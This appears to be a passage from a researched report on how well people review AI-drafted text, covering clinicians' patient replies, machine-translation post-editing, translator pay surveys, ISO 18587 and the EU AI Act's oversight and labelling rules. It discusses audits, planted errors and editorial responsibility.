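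Among people who had proposed an edit before, the gap shrinks from 22 points to eight. By the same calculation, reviewers rejected about 28% of newcomers' edits and 12% of everyone else's. Much of the signal therefore comes from whether the person is a newcomer.

The researchers also trained a model to predict which edits reviewers would reject, using the person's history and features of the post and the edit. At one setting, the model sends 52.3% of edits to priority review and catches 80.8% of the edits that reviewers would reject. If the overall rejection rate stays the same, reviewers would have rejected about 6% of the remaining edits.

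Editors could use such a model to decide which AI suggestions to look at first. But it learns from reviewers' decisions and treats every accepted edit as a good one. If reviewers regularly approve a certain kind of error, the model will rate such edits as safe and move them to the back of the queue.

### What to add to the logs

Logs can show that an approval came too fast for anyone to have read the text, but a longer delay doesn't prove that someone did. In Groningen, clinicians took a median of 53 seconds between last opening a message and starting from a draft they would largely keep. That is enough time to read both the message and the draft, but the clinicians could have spent it on something else.

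Logs also don't show whether the accepted text was right. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that their results point to "safe use", but they measured how much wording clinicians changed and how long the clinicians took, not whether the replies were safe. Keeping 90% of a draft is fine if the draft was sound, and even a reply that keeps only 10% of a bad draft may include its error.

The easiest extra data to collect are later corrections. A patient writes back to say that the dose is wrong, a programmer undoes a change, or a user restores the earlier version of a post. Linking these events to the original approval shows which accepted suggestions caused trouble. They give only a minimum count, because someone has to notice the error first. The woman with nausea might never have known that her doctor should have asked about pregnancy.

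Random expert audits can find errors that nobody has reported. The experts need to grade the drafts as well as the final texts, because the final texts alone don't show how many errors were caught. Suppose they examine 600 patient messages and find serious errors in ten of the replies that clinicians sent. The clinicians caught three-quarters of the errors if the drafts contained 40, but none if the drafts contained only those ten.

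Auditors should choose most messages at random, including those that clinicians edited heavily. Once they have graded enough messages, they can test whether fast approvals or lightly edited drafts contain more missed errors. If so, a hospital or publisher could check more of those in later audits, while still choosing some messages at random in case the pattern changes.

Planted errors give a quicker answer, at least for the kinds of error planted. Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command. A translation program could similarly remove a "no" from the draft on the screen and restore it before delivery if the editor missed it. With patient messages, the software would have to hold back any reply that still contained the planted error, and the delay could be harmful.

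To find out whether the drafts themselves cause omissions, researchers also need replies written without drafts. Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 25 physicians to receive drafts immediately and another 27 to receive them three weeks later, but they compared only time and length. A study with the same design could have experts grade the replies from both groups and count how often each group left out a question the doctor should have asked.

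## What translators report and what rules expect of human review

Most post-editors are paid by the word, so their rate has to cover the time they spend checking the machine translation. Surveys show what these rates are and how translators feel about them. The rules on human review contain little about pay or deadlines, although they only work if reviewers have time to read the translation.

### Pay per word and time per sentence

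The most detailed figures on pay come from Belgium. *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) covers 176 freelancers, whom the researchers recruited in the summer of 2024 through the Belgian translators' chamber and the researchers' own social media. About half offered post-editing, mostly to translation agencies. Agencies paid an average of about €0.10 a word for translation and roughly 40% less, about €0.06, for post-editing.

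At a 40% discount, a post-editor has to work 67% faster than a translator to earn the same per hour. In the company records that Terribile analysed, post-editing was 66% faster on average. The two figures come from different people and years, so the close match is a coincidence, but it suggests that the discount can offset all of the average time saving. The effect varies widely by language pair. At the speeds Terribile recorded, the same discount would raise hourly earnings by 38% for English into French and cut them by 44% for English into Swedish.

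A post-editor who is paid €0.06 a word and wants to earn €40 an hour can spend 90 minutes on 1,000 words. Spending one minute comparing each of the 50 or so sentences with the source would take 50 of those minutes, before any typing. Extra checks are unpaid under per-word rates, which is probably one reason 59 of the 81 Belgian freelancers who gave a view preferred hourly pay for post-editing. But the freelancers reported only nine agency arrangements priced by the hour, compared with 63 priced by the source word. Only 21% were satisfied with their income from agency post-editing.

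GTS Translation's *The State of Machine Translation Post-Editing (MTPE) in 2025* (2025) reports the discounts translators say they offer for post-editing, whereas the Belgian figures are the rates agencies actually pay, so the two can differ without contradicting each other. About half of the GTS respondents said they gave no discount, and those who did usually took off 10% to 30%. GTS, itself a translation company, sent its questions to 3,300 freelancers, and 212 answered. Its stated margin of error, 6.68%, covers only random sampling error, not the possibility that the 6% who replied differ from everyone else.

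### Deadlines, quality and who pays for errors

ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) is much larger, with 1,322 respondents, 654 of them freelancers. Industry associations run it with a university network and a European Commission group. Recruitment is by open invitation. In *Final week to contribute to the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) 2026* (2025), the Knowledge Centre on Translation and Interpretation asked language professionals, companies, students and trainers to fill in the next edition online.

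In the 2025 European Language Industry Survey (ELIS), 23% of freelancers were considering giving up freelance work, partly because of the move to cheaper post-editing. Freelancers reported fewer rush jobs, though ELIS Research thinks this may be because there was less work. Their opinion of how clients review their work fell almost to its 2021 level. Organisations' own language departments named time pressure as an important new challenge.

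Of GTS's 212 respondents, 66% called machine output acceptable but in need of significant edits, and 21% called it poor. These figures include answers from 25 people who said they had never done any post-editing.

The surveys reveal little about who pays when an error gets through. Most freelancers in the European survey said it was virtually impossible to negotiate payment terms or general conditions with large language companies. A contract's general conditions would normally settle liability, so many freelancers probably have to accept the agency's liability terms.

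The International Federation of Translators (FIT) represents translators' associations worldwide. According to its *Position and Discussion Papers*, FIT drew attention to risks and consequences in a 2021 paper on post-editing, opposed replacing interpreters with "unsupervised, unrevised" machine interpreting and translation in a 2024 paper, and demanded immediate attention to threats to translators' mental health in a June 2025 paper on wellbeing. FIT advocates for the profession, so it has an interest in more and better-paid human review, but that doesn't mean it is wrong about the risks.

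### Errors that a survey can't count

Translators can report a rate or a deadline, but not errors they didn't notice. Their impressions are a weak substitute, since most translators in the highlighting experiments thought the highlights hadn't helped them find errors. ELIS Research warns that its data are "not objective and verifiable" and partly reflect the mood of the market.

Low pay plausibly leads to missed errors, but these surveys can't be used to test that. The freelancers in van Tellingen and colleagues' study were well paid and unhurried but still missed more than a third of the planted errors in plain post-editing, so better conditions aren't a complete remedy. A proper test would randomly vary the fee or the time allowed for the same texts and count the planted errors that remained.

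Companies may not know the answer for their own work. Only 16% of the language companies in the European survey used quality evaluation tools. The companies watched revenue, gross margin and cash flow most closely.

### What ISO 18587 asks of a post-editor

Of the three rules considered here, ISO 18587 describes the work most closely. Its requirements cover only full post-editing, with guidance on light post-editing in an annex. The 2017 edition requires the post-editor to read the machine output, judge whether it needs rewording, and use the source text to understand and correct it. The result must match the source in content. An editor who reads only the Dutch and doesn't notice that *geen* is missing has therefore not followed the standard.

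The standard also requires a post-editor to have either a degree in translation, a degree in another subject plus two years' full-time professional experience, or five years' experience. Post-editors should know the typical errors of machine translation and be able to judge whether a draft is worth editing.

The standard sets no minimum time per page and no maximum share of missed errors. A company can pay a certification body to audit its procedures, but the certificate doesn't measure what editors catch. Following the standard is voluntary unless a contract requires it. In the European survey, the number of companies certified for post-editing was stagnating, and 22% of language departments didn't ask their suppliers for any certificate.

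### Article 14 and automation bias

Unusually for a law, the EU's AI Act names automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

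An editor could complete training on automation bias and still approve drafts without reading them. Article 14 requires something closer to a second check only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For those systems, two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though both start from the system's answer.

Article 14 will seldom apply to post-editing because it covers only high-risk systems. These are mainly systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, policing or asylum, or built into regulated products. Even in the listed areas, a system that performs only a minor or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category. The Act's preamble gives examples such as translating initial documents and improving the language of finished drafts.

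The duties aren't in force yet either. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Article 50(4) and the price of skipping review

Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, affects editors far more directly. Organisations that publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it. They can omit the label if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

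Under the European Commission's July guidelines (2026), human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text, and at a minimum checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and does so in practice. Spell-checking, automated review, "cursory editorial approval" and editorial policies that nobody applies don't qualify.

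An AI-supported translation that a person has reviewed is one example that qualifies, if the original article was written by a human. This implies that the same translation would need a label without review if it concerned a matter of public interest. The guidelines don't explicitly require the reviewer to compare the translation with the source, though it's hard to see how anyone could check its substance otherwise.

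The rule covers texts such as news articles, listed companies' reports to investors and public health notices, but not novels, ordinary product descriptions, advice to a client or documents on a company's internal network. A publisher loses the exemption if an AI tool makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, so it should run any AI polishing before the review.

In the Belgian survey, 39% of freelancers said they had at least occasionally sold post-editing as translation without telling the client that they had used a machine. A publisher who buys such a text may believe that no AI was involved, and so may not know that there is a decision to make.

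### An editor who approves every draft in seconds

Suppose a news site publishes 600-word machine-translated articles, and its editor approves each one after ten seconds. Reading both the source and the translation, about 1,200 words in total, would take more than three and a half minutes even at 330 words a minute, the top of the range that Terribile cites.

| Rule | What it requires here | Evidence of review | Would it reveal this editor? |
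|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 18587 | Reading the draft and using the source to correct it | An audit of procedures, if the company wants a certificate | Only if the auditor looks at working times or rereads texts |
| Article 14 | Probably nothing, since the system isn't high-risk | For high-risk systems, logs that the user keeps for at least six months | Only if the system is high-risk and its logs record each approval |
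| Article 50(4) | Examining the substance, including the facts, or else a label | No fixed form; the publisher has to be able to show compliance | Only if someone asks for proof and the times are on record |

This editor's approval clearly fails the Commission's test, but the failure is harder to detect. Publishers can sign a code of practice on AI-generated content, which the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have accepted as adequate for showing compliance, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). Publishers who don't sign must prove compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. Authorities may act on a complaint or on their own initiative, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

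An editor could also produce a record of edits without reviewing anything, for example by moving a comma in every article. The Commission does not count a purely grammatical check as review. If authorities took changes to the text as proof of review, they would clear this editor and suspect a careful one who had found nothing to correct.

Workload is easier to check. If the site gives one editor 150 of these articles in an eight-hour day, each gets 3.2 minutes, which is less than it takes to read both versions. An inspector could see from the schedule alone that the review can't have happened as required. Checking the schedule only catches impossible workloads, however, and would miss an editor who has enough time to review properly but doesn't.

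### Responsibility without time to check

The argument for naming a responsible person is that people check more carefully when they have to answer for errors, though experiments on accountability give little idea of how large this effect is. Readers also know where to send corrections when someone is named. The European Commission wants the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility to be easy to find, to support public accountability and trust.

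Naming an editor as responsible doesn't help one who has 3.2 minutes per article. It only settles in advance who will take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that folds in a crash, because the human takes the blame and so protects a system they had little control over. A company may even buy more unreliable machine output because an editor's signature makes it look safe. The freelancers who can't negotiate their general conditions are obvious candidates for this position.

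Both arguments can be right, depending on whether the responsible person also controls the time allowed for review. Under Article 50(4), the responsible party can be a company, an editorial board or an individual. Naming the publisher puts the risk on the party that sets the deadline and the fee, and gives it a reason to pay for checking. Naming a freelance post-editor who controls neither mostly shifts the consequences of errors to someone who can't prevent them. The law firm Stephenson Harwood (2026) advises companies to review their contracts so that whoever makes the decisions also has the duty to label. That would be fair to post-editors as long as those decisions include how much time they get.

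An editor without enough time also needs a way to say so. Article 50(4) provides one by allowing a publisher that can't afford a real review to publish the text with a label. The label doesn't replace an editor who could reject bad suggestions, but readers will at least not assume that somebody checked the text. For that to work, the editor must be able to return a draft marked "not reviewed" without losing the fee or the next job.
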